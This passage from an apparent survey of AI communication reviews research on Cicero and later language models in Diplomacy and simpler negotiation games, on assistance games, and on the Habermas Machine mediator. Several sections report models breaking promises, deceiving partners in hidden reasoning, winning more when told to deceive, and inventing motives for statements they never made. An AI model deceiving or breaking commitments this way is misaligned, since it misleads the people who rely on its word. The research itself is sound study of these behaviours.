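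Of these conditions, the one that allowed only messages about moves did best. It added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect could be zero. Starting position made a much larger difference, with France gaining 2.8 more centres than Russia.

They then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero playing the remaining powers. This time the people knew they would face an AI. Before each round of talks, they entered their planned moves. During the talks, they marked their own lies and any messages they received that they thought were lies. Cicero won 20 of the games.

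To find broken commitments, the researchers used a program that extracted promised moves from messages and compared them with the final orders. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move they had not originally planned.

| Sender and recipient | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
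| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. They also seem to have broken more commitments, but that comparison is unreliable. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of those flagged by the program used to detect broken commitments really were broken commitments, and the program can't detect a betrayed alliance if nobody named a particular move. The rates of broken commitments are also percentages of all messages, many of which promise nothing, so they don't show what share of its promises Cicero kept.

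People didn't give Cicero credit for its record. They took 14.4% of its messages for lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were also poor at detecting lies, catching only five of the 45 that people told each other. By their own marking, they lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with about 2% of their messages to people. This looks like another form of the machine penalty.

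In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Jonathan May, one of the researchers, calls Cicero's messages "garbage" that doesn't reflect what the agent is doing. His description is hard to reconcile with Zijlstra's account or with the low rate of broken commitments. The experiments do support the more limited conclusion that Cicero succeeded mostly because of its moves.

It remains unclear how much talking helped Cicero against people. Copies of the same program can predict one another fairly well without speaking, so talk had less to add in those games than it might among strangers. Nobody in this research tested a silent Cicero against people who were free to negotiate, and those people might well have joined forces against a neighbour that never answered. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight tactics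 in human games, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of them more in a given year tended to gain more centres that year. The correlations were modest, between 0.13 and 0.24, and may partly arise because players who are doing well have more to offer and more people to talk to.

Moves alone can also mislead players. Zijlstra once played the silent version of Diplomacy as Austria against Diplodocus, another Meta agent. Diplodocus first moved into one of his home centres, which normally means war, and then repeatedly gave his units support they didn't need. He read this as an offer of friendship and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus attacked at once.

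### Language models that negotiate without a planner

Cicero needed a planner and data from thousands of human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets current language models play from written instructions alone. The model under test played France against six copies of a small model. The researchers tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises from France's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them.

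Of the four models, which included Qwen3 and Mistral Small, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. The rates differed widely by type of promise. Depending on the model, France broke 10% to 30% of its promises to stay neutral, but 60% to 78% of those to join an attack and 66% to 76% of those to support another player's unit.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises would limit them most. The pattern may also reflect how hard each promise is to keep. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but keeping a promise of support takes a correctly written order for the right unit at the right time. The models often failed at this in the benchmark games, where the software rejected 6% to 14% of orders as invalid and support orders gave particular trouble. Some of the broken promises probably resulted from mistaken orders.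 The judges add further noise, since repeated runs of GPT-4o agreed on 84% of a sample of messages, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

A later experiment, *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), had people play against language models in a simplified four-player relative of the board game Risk. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two regions and sees only the territories next to their own. Players can negotiate in private and send troops to support one another, but nothing enforces their deals. Forty people played 82 games, each with one person against three models. Models then played from the same 82 starting positions without any people.

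People kept 65.4% of their agreements. The mixed pool of models kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, which was clearly more than people did. The paper's figures show that people were significantly less reliable only in comparison with Gemini, though its summary makes this claim about language models in general. The pool of models also promised support about six times as often as people, who did so in about one of every 16 deals, so the models had more promises to keep that required them to use their troops.

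The researchers also read the private reasoning that each model wrote before it spoke, to find messages meant to deceive. They found such messages in 20.2% of the pool's negotiations and in 31.2% of Gemini's. Gemini kept more of its agreements than the average model but also deceived more often. A player can hide a goal, or invent a reason for a request, and still carry out every move it agreed to, so Gemini's kept promises alone would overstate its honesty. The researchers had no record of what the human players were thinking, so there is no comparable figure for people.

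Talk mattered much more here than in Cicero's games against itself. When the researchers barred one agent from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. Telling it to deceive where necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%. It then deceived in 83.0% of negotiations, up from 21.1%, and kept 62.2% of its agreements, down from 70.6%. An instruction to bargain harder raised the win rate almost as much, to 30.9%. These gains came against other language models, which accept most offers without a counter-offer, and people might be quicker to punish a liar. Telling an agent to deal with only one partner raised the share of agreements it kept to 77.0%, which is consistent with agents taking more care with a partner they will need again.

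### Announcements that the models did not choose

Diplomacy and its relatives are so complicated that a broken commitment may be a blunder. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, used games simple enough to calculate the effect of every move. They tested nine models in six one-round games, with groups of three to five players:

- In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone suffers a large loss unless at least one player accepts a small cost.
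- In the Diner's Dilemma, players split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish.
- In the El Farol Bar game, going out is fun only if fewer than half of the players go.
- In the fishing game, each player catches up to five fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three per player.
- In the public goods game, players put up to five tokens into a pot, which grows by half before they share it.
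- In the Weakest Link game, the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, and effort is costly.

The researchers chose the model's announcement for it ("You publicly announced: catch 2 fish"), told it what the others had announced, and asked for its actual move. No other players were present. The researchers covered every combination of announcements, asked five times for each, and took the most common answer. On average, the models' moves differed from their assigned announcements in 56.6% of cases.

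The researchers determined who would gain from a deviation by assuming that everyone else would do what they had announced. They sorted deviations into four kinds and measured how often the models chose each kind when it was available.

| Deviation | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | How often models chose it when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
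| Altruistic | Does not gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | No better off | 19.3% |

One of their examples from the fishing game shows why the sorting is needed. Three players can safely catch nine fish between them. The model has announced two and the others four each, for a total of ten. If everyone sticks to this, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. If the model catches one fish instead, it gets one and the others still get four each. Shi and colleagues count this as a win-win lie, but the other two players would probably not object to it.

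A group should worry most about selfish deviations, and the models differed widely in these, which the average doesn't show. In the public goods game, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the larger of the two Qwen3 models gave less than they had announced whenever they could. The smaller Qwen3 model always gave what it had announced. But it also missed most of the harmless gains available in the Weakest Link game, so it may have been reliable as much because of weak reasoning as good faith.

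The researchers also had GPT-5.1 grade the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations, on a scale from no mention of the announcement to explicit strategic thinking about it. GPT-5.1 graded about half as not mentioning the announcement.

| Model | Moves that differed from the announcement | Share of these whose reasoning never mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% |
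| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 54.0% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 59% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the promise-breaking is unreflective pursuit of payoff, not deliberate deception. The grades are weak evidence of what a model considered, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning and some companies filter the reasoning their models display. But a simple calculation also supports the conclusion. A player that considers the others' announcements and ignores its own would depart from its announcement in half of all cases when it has two options, and in five cases out of six when it has six. Three of the games have two options and three have six, so the average is 66.7%, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. Several other models came close.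 These models seem to have given their own announcements no special weight.

### Whether that counts as breaking a promise

People usually promise things they are willing to do, but these models could not choose what they promised. Many of the announcements were ones no sensible player would have made, such as an offer to catch two fish when that would ruin the lake. There was also no one to rely on the announcements, so nobody was deceived. The models had an explicit instruction to maximise their own payout and none to keep their word.

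A language model's only record of what it said earlier is normally the text in its context, so an invented announcement looks much like a real one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began one explanation with "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more", giving a motive for an announcement it had never made. Agents also take over commitments that they didn't make. If one agent tells Ana that it will do the budget and another finishes the evening's work from the first agent's notes, Ana will still expect a budget.

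On balance, these are broken commitments in the broad sense used here, but the experiment can't show that the models are liars. It shows that recording a commitment in an agent's instructions is not enough to make the agent honour it, at least when the instructions also tell it to maximise its own payoff. Developers who want agents to keep inherited commitments will probably have to tell them to explicitly, then test whether they do.

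A model that writes its own announcement can announce the move it was going to make anyway, which removes many of the conflicts that Shi and colleagues built into their games. Breaking assigned commitments therefore doesn't imply that a model would probably break its own, contrary to what they argue. GPT-5.2 mostly kept the conditional promises it wrote itself, though in a repeated game that gave both players a reason to cooperate. In two of Shi and colleagues' games, by contrast, the selfish move is best whatever the others do, as in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

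Models did write their own messages in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026). Four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played ten rounds of four games against copies of themselves. In half the matches, each player sent one sentence before every move. Without messages, players switched moves between rounds 63.8% of the time, more often than if they had tossed a coin. With messages, they switched 18.9% of the time.

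Most of that drop came from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, which switched moves almost every round without messages. In the other two models, switching fell by 14.5 percentage points for Gemma 2 and 8.3 for Falcon 3. Messages also made the mutually beneficial outcome more common and raised average payoffs in all four games. In follow-up tests on Qwen, a message made the model's choice of move more certain within a round and made its preferences drift less between rounds.

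A steadier partner is easier to plan around, but it may not be honest. An agent that promises to cooperate and then defects in all ten rounds would get a perfect score on this measure. Lorè and colleagues did not report how often agents' moves matched their messages, which a partner would most want to know.

### Plans first, or words first

Cicero and S# both choose a plan and then put it into words. The other language models described here write messages and choose moves in separate steps, linked only by the model's own tendency to be consistent. Basing messages on plans should lead to more kept promises, and the results fit that. S# usually did what it had said it would, and Cicero's messages generally matched its plans, while general-purpose models in Diplomacy broke a third to a half of their promises.

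The comparison is loose because Cicero's figures are broken commitments per message, while those for the later models are per promise. The opponents and detection methods also differed. GPT-5.2's good record shows that a model with no separate planner can reliably keep promises when the payoffs favour keeping them. To isolate the effect of the design, researchers would have to run the same language model in the same game, once writing messages from a fixed plan and once choosing its words and moves separately.

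Cicero's plan governed what it said about its moves, but not its excuses, its claims about itself, or its decision to say nothing. A developer could partly fix this by requiring an agent to notify everyone it has made a promise to as soon as its plan changes. This would be a serious handicap in Diplomacy, because the agent would warn every player it was about to betray, but only a minor one for an agent that shares a calendar or a budget with several people.

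A stored plan also helps developers tell a lie from a change of mind. When Cicero breaks a commitment, they can look up what it intended when it made the promise. With the other models, researchers had to infer intent from written reasoning, which may be brief, filtered or made up after the fact. Wongkamjan and colleagues, who couldn't read their human players' plans directly either, partly solved this problem by asking for the players' intended moves before anyone had spoken. Researchers could ask the same of a language model, although it might then treat its answer as another statement it is free to ignore.

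## Telling an AI what people value: assistance games

Cicero had to tell people its plan, whereas an AI assistant has to learn from people what they want. People can say what they want, demonstrate it, or correct the assistant after it acts.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled the problem of telling an AI what a person wants as a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, and after each step both receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both of their actions, and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her act.

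The robot's goal is always to serve the person, and only its information about her changes. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should make her some, but it shouldn't want coffee itself. Since the robot and the person gain from the same outcomes, neither has a reason to deceive the other. Chatbots usually learn from people's ratings instead, and *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can reward deception, because a misleading answer may fool people into rating it highly.

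### Why acting well isn't the best way to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that doing a task well while a robot watches is sometimes not the best way for a person to teach the robot that task. An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, relies on the person doing the task well. It looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acts as if nobody were watching, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples, but not that the preference is slight, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that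 she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51. By the same calculation for two paperclips, making one of each is the best choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

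The researchers also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid before the robot took over, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. Demonstrations designed to teach beat expert demonstrations on every measure. In one case, the expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while the teaching demonstration visited both good areas. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach, even when the software assumes they don't.

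### Reading an action literally or as a hint

Suppose Ana leaves a grant application with an AI agent overnight. The agent has to write the project description. Ana wants either a short version or a detailed one, and the agent assigns them equal probability. Before leaving, she has time for one edit. She can fix the typos, which helps equally in both versions, or add a source, which helps only in the detailed one. She fixes the typos.

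If Ana isn't thinking about what the agent will learn, she always fixes the typos when she wants the short version, and does so half the time when she wants the detailed one. The probability that she wants the short version is then

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 67%.

If she knows that the agent is learning from her, she has a reason to add a source whenever she wants the detailed version, because only that edit gives her wish away. Say she remembers to do this nine times in ten. The probability of the short version becomes

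(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%.

She loses nothing by teaching here, since the two edits are equally useful, and it raises the agent's overall chance of writing the right version from 75% to 95%.

Both calculations use the same edit and differ only in what Ana would have done if she had wanted the detailed version. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a distinctive feature of assistance games is that how the robot should update its beliefs depends on the person's whole strategy as well as on the action it saw.

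Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, worked out how the person and robot should behave over many steps. They call a person who chooses actions partly to inform the robot "pedagogic", and a robot that expects this "pragmatic". Each side's behaviour depends on the other's, so the method looks for two strategies that are consistent with each other. It also allows for human error. The person chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is how well the team can expect to do after that action and β measures how reliably she picks the best one. An action whose chance of success is 0.2 higher than an alternative's is 1.2 times as likely to be chosen when β is 1, and 2.7 times as likely when β is 5.

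They tested the method in a simulated kitchen where the robot doesn't know the recipe and the person can't name it. In one scene, the robot thinks she wants salad, but she wants soup. She waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot learns too little from this, while a pragmatic one reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. With four possible recipes, the pairs succeeded this often:

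| How reliably the person chooses | Expert person, literal robot | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

The two columns differ in the person's behaviour as well as the robot's, so the table doesn't show what a pragmatic robot would do with someone who isn't teaching. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) separates the two changes, using artificial teachers and learners. The score is the learner's accuracy at inferring goals multiplied by its accuracy at reaching them. With few demonstrations, a literal learner with an ordinary teacher scored 0.15. Making the learner pragmatic raised the score to 0.52 with the same kind of teacher, and a teacher that tried to be informative raised it to 0.62, so most of the gain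 came from the learner.

### When to ask

The agent could also just ask Ana which version she wants. Suppose the right version saves her 60 minutes of rewriting, the wrong one saves her nothing, and answering costs her c minutes. If the agent writes the likelier version without asking, it saves her 60p minutes on average, where p is the probability that it is right. If it asks, it saves her 60 − c. Asking is therefore better when

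c < 60(1 − p).

At 67%, the agent should ask when the interruption would take less than 20 minutes of Ana's time, and at 91%, only when it would take less than about five and a half minutes.

This assumes that Ana's answer is always correct. Suppose instead that she misreads the question and gives the wrong answer one time in ten. At 67%, the question is now worth at most 14 minutes. At 91%, it is worth nothing, even if answering is free, because a question is useful only if some answer would change what the agent does. If Ana answered "detailed", the agent would still put the short version slightly ahead, at 53%, and would write it.

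Assistance games give an agent a reason to ask questions, because removing its uncertainty raises the reward it shares with the user. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that standard chatbot training discourages clarifying questions, since it rewards single replies that people rate highly. A question scores poorly if the rater wanted an answer, even when it would have saved the user an hour.

### From kitchens to houses

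For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were very few possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed by using the fact that the person has full information. This made larger problems solvable, and in their optimal solutions the person taught the robot, which interpreted her actions as teaching.

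Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game based on Minecraft, in which a person builds a house from blocks and an assistant helps without knowing the design. The building area allows more than 10^400 designs, while earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant can't chat and sees only what the person does. Both of them gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

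An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm gave almost no help. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the likely rewards, and a separate search procedure to plan from these predictions.

A simulated person working alone made 200 changes to blocks and completed 71% of the house. With AssistanceZero, the simulated person made 158 changes and the pair completed 80%. In a study with 16 people, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Participants found the assistant much more helpful than one trained mainly by imitation and nearly as helpful as an expert human.

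The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls one layer too high. When the person broke a single block of the extra layer, the assistant took this to mean that the walls should be lower and removed the rest of the layer.

### Why members of a group may misreport what they want

The assistant in Minecraft could trust what the person showed it because she had nothing to gain by misleading it. That changes when an assistant serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise a group's total reward while each member tries to maximise their own, so the members compete for influence over it.

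Suppose Ana wants to spend 30% of the grant on travel and Ben wants to spend 50%. To learn what they want, the AI agent averages sample budgets that they draw up. If both are honest, it settles on 40%. But if Ana submits a budget with 10% for travel, the average is the 30% she wants. Ben can exaggerate upward in the same way. If each keeps responding to the other, Ana ends up at 0% and Ben at 100%. The agent then spends 50% on travel, which is what Ben wanted, and has learned almost nothing about how far apart their preferences were.

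A second paper titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) showed that this works against a widely used family of learning algorithms, which match the average features of the demonstrations they receive. Members can quickly compute the misleading demonstration that benefits them most, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent manipulation. The paper gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to learn from conversations on Twitter. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by sending it extreme messages.

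A better way of combining preferences can't fully solve this. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as stated in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, if there are at least three possible outcomes and no single person dictates the choice, somebody will sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. This can happen under the Borda rule in the earlier example, where three of five colleagues ranked the answers A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A, so B won with 70% to A's 60%. If one of the three falsely puts B last, B drops to 60% and ties with A. If two do so, A wins. Standard training of language models ranks answers in roughly this way, so people who supply the comparisons could do the same.

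Choosing partly at random doesn't help much. Gibbard extended the theorem to such rules in 1978, and Fickinger and colleagues applied his result to robots that learn from demonstrations. The only rules under which nobody needs to consider what others will do are lotteries over rules of two unattractive kinds: those with only two possible outcomes and those that let a single person choose from a fixed menu.

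### Ways to keep people honest

The theorem assumes that people could have any preferences. If everyone has one ideal travel share and dislikes a budget more the further it is from that ideal, the agent can choose a budget in a way that gives no one a reason to lie. For example, if a third colleague, Carla, wants 40%, the agent can pick the middle of the three reports instead of the average. Ana then gains nothing by claiming 0%, because the middle report is still Carla's. She could change the result only by claiming more than 40%, which would move it further from her ideal. Fickinger and colleagues don't rely on this method, because in realistic tasks people may like two very different options and dislike the compromise between them.

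Another solution is to charge people for the losses that their reports impose on others. In theory, this can make honest reporting each person's best strategy, but it requires payments between users and the system, and a group may not want to settle its disagreements that way.

Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from actions that have real consequences for the people who take them. If Ana had to work for a year with the travel budget she submitted, claiming 10% would make her miss trips she wanted to take. They call a system "collegial" if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions. They proved that when these direct consequences matter enough, every member does best by acting on their real preferences, whatever rule the robot uses. Weaker consequences also reduce manipulation. In a vote among three people over three options, a voter could manipulate the outcome under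 a third of possible preferences. When the voter's own choice mattered as much to them as the robot's, the share fell to a ninth.

In the first of the two papers, a robot learns what people prefer by letting them take turns at the controls. But while one person is in control, the results suit that person rather than the whole group. The robot therefore has to learn enough about everyone while leaving enough time to serve the group as a whole.

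All of this works because people have a lot to lose by lying through their actions. If Ana only types "I hate travelling", she loses nothing by exaggerating. She can explain her wishes more precisely in words than with a sample budget, but she can also mislead the agent more easily.

### Whether alignment needs language

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that language is necessary for any robust alignment of values. The main argument has three premises:

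1. Aligning an AI's values is a principal–agent problem, which can arise whenever one party (the principal) gives another (the agent) a task to do on its behalf.
2. Principal–agent problems are fundamentally about transferring information, and not about conflicting values as such.
3. Language is a uniquely powerful way to transfer information, because people can combine words to be as specific as they like.

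Economics supports the second premise. In standard models, an employer who knows everything the employee knows can write a contract that makes the employee do exactly what the employer wants, even if their goals conflict. So conflicting goals are not enough to cause the problem. Nor are they necessary. Suppose Ana thinks of a number, and she and the agent both win a prize only if the agent guesses it. Their goals are identical, but the agent will probably fail.

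I expect many readers to accept the first premise, but the second is doubtful for AI. A contract works on an employee who responds to incentives, but a model with the wrong objective may keep pursuing it even if its developers fully understand the mistake. LaCroix's later paper, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, accepts that misspecified objectives can cause misalignment in AI, unlike in the economic case. A defender could cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' claim that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because anyone who could write down the right objective could program it. But people often can't write it down, and better communication can't convey information they don't have.

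The conclusion is also stronger than the third premise allows, because even if language is the best way to convey values, other ways may be good enough. LaCroix considers whether an AI could learn values from behaviour alone, and objects that many different goals can explain the same behaviour, that people don't always act in line with their goals, and that watching them is slow. Assistance games answer part of this objection, since they can allow for human error, and a person who is trying to teach can rule out many of the alternative goals. AssistanceZero helped people with designs it had never seen, even though they told it nothing in words.

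That success depended on houses being fairly alike and on people having a chance to show what they wanted. But many values concern situations that haven't come up yet. Ana might rather lose the grant than exaggerate, but her edits can't show this until she has an opportunity to exaggerate, and by then the agent may already have done so. She can tell the agent beforehand in one sentence. This supports LaCroix's weaker fallback claim, that language is highly valuable for alignment.

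Fluent language is clearly not sufficient for alignment, and LaCroix doesn't claim it is. The 2024 paper even says that language models' output is literally meaningless and that readers project meaning onto it. But it also allows that a purely functional grasp of language could be enough for some alignment problems, and current models come close to such a grasp for ordinary requests. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol followed instructions less accurately when its simulated users disagreed, although it presumably understood their words just as well.

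### Telling people what the AI thinks they want

A person can't teach well without knowing what the robot has already learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's choices depend only on the state of the world and its beliefs about θ, and the person's choices depend only on those and θ itself. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person can work out the robot's beliefs by watching it, but an agent that uses language could tell the person what it believes.

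Suppose answering a question would take Ana ten minutes. If the agent is 67% confident and asks, it saves her 50 minutes. Instead, it could write, "I think you want the short version, so I'll start on that unless you tell me otherwise." If reading this takes one minute and correcting a wrong guess takes ten more, she will spend a little over four minutes on average, and the agent will save her nearly 56. This works only if she reads the message in time and corrects a wrong guess. She might also accept a plausible guess that is slightly wrong, particularly if she hadn't decided what she wanted.

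If the agent shows everyone its estimates of what each person in the group wants, it makes this kind of exaggeration easier. Ana needed to know that Ben's budget had 50% for travel before she could choose her misleading 10%. But if the agent shows each person only its estimate of what they want, Ben can't point out that Ana flies to every conference she can, so the agent has to weigh one risk against the other.

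### When both sides adapt

In most assistance games, only the AI learns. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead studies a repeated game in which both sides learn, and gives an efficient algorithm for each. It compares their total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best pair of strategies would have earned. The result depends on the person following the algorithm, which real people may not do.

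In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) tested two-way adaptation in a navigation task. The AI had to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid but saw only the 3-by-3 area around itself, while its partner saw the whole map. The partner could send short messages, such as a direction or a number of steps, and the AI could send requests and proposals. When both sides could adapt, they reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts, compared with 70.3% when only the AI could. They also took fewer steps on average (53.8 compared with 59.7).

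The partner in this task was a program that imitated a person, so the experiment doesn't show that people would adapt in the same way. The one-way version also lacked several features of the two-way version, including a component that guided the partner, so the 15-point difference isn't due to two-way messages alone. Li and Song limit how far each side can drift from its original behaviour. Such a limit would be important with real people, since an agent could otherwise make its job easier by changing what they ask for.

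### When the agent misjudges how people communicate

Suppose Ana was only fixing typos, but the agent assumes she was teaching it. It is 91% confident when it should be 67%, so it doesn't ask a question that would take her ten minutes to answer. It saves her 40 minutes on average instead of 50. If it makes the opposite mistake and misses her hint, it asks when it didn't need to, and saves her 50 minutes instead of about 55. With these numbers, reading too much into her edit wastes about twice as much of her time as reading too little into it.

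Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied how well the robot expected the person to act. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from her. If it expected perfection, it couldn't distinguish between the many preferences that would lead to the same perfect route. It did best when it expected her to act well but make some mistakes.

A person and a robot can both reason well and still settle on different codes, as separately trained agents can in Hanabi. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. People tend to press the button that matches the object's color, and a robot that expects the opposite will bring them the wrong object every time.

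The standard game also assumes that θ never changes, so it treats someone who changes her mind as someone who makes mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a robot that can defer to a person with limited rationality, who may not be able to identify the best option herself. But the model assumes that both the robot and the person know exactly how limited her rationality is. A real agent would have to estimate this from the same behaviour it uses to learn her preferences.

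In a group, the agent also has to allow for people exaggerating their preferences to influence the outcome. If Ana gives the agent a budget on Monday with 10% for travel and another on Friday with 30%, she may have made a mistake, changed her mind or stopped exaggerating. If she made a mistake, the agent should probably average the two figures, but otherwise it should use the second. It can ask her which it was, but if she was exaggerating on Monday, she has little reason to admit it.

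## Helping a group reach agreement: AI mediators and AI members

An AI can help a group's members find a position they all accept and leave the decision to them, whereas an agent in an assistance game works out what people want and then acts for them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the Habermas Machine, a mediator of this kind that they built at Google DeepMind and tested in the UK. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

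### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of about five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never talk to each other. For each question, the process takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, about 65 words on average.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the 16 drafts.
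4. A simulated election combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this with new drafts until it has several winners to show the group.
5. The members rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises the chosen statement. The system drafts revised versions, the members rank them, and everyone then says whether they prefer the best revised statement or the original one.

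The drafting model trained on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the ranking model trained on those participants' rankings.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Ella have won their grant and disagree about using it for conference travel. To keep things simple, say the model drafts only three statements. One would pay for everyone to travel, one would pay only for people who are presenting, and one would pay for nobody and buy equipment instead. The second model predicts these rankings:

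| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Everyone | Presenters | Nobody |
| Carla | Presenters | Everyone | Nobody |
| Dev and Ella | Nobody | Presenters | Everyone |

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements two at a time. "Presenters" beats "everyone" by three to two, with the votes of Carla, Dev and Ella. It also beats "nobody" by three to two, with the votes of Ana, Ben and Carla, so it wins, although only Carla ranks it first. If the majorities form a cycle, so that no statement beats all the others, the method uses the size of each majority to determine the winner.

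The rule also stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. If the model wrote two versions of "everyone", Ana and Ben might each rank a different one first. "Nobody" would then have the most first choices, but "presenters" would still beat every other statement head to head.

When the five see the winning statement, Dev objects that it sets no limit on spending. The revised version allows up to a tenth of the grant to be spent on presenters, with the rest going to equipment. Dev and Ella like this version better.

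### What happened in the experiments

The research had 5,734 participants in total. To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but members still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were amateurs and had no chance to revise their drafts after criticism, so a professional might do better.

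A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The article's summary also lists perceived fairness as an advantage, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the panel thought the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

In three further samples, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply favour a text they have worked on, the researchers ran another 50 groups in which some later statements took the critiques into account and others ignored them. Members ranked higher the statements that used their critiques.

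Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by asking people for their positions before and after the session. The agreement score is the larger side's share of the group minus the smaller side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by 6 to 9 points in the three samples. In one of them, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

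In another 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and the score didn't change. They didn't talk to each other, so the comparison shows that mediation does more than reading other people's views, but not that it does more than conversation. A human mediator may have the same effect as an AI, since views converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

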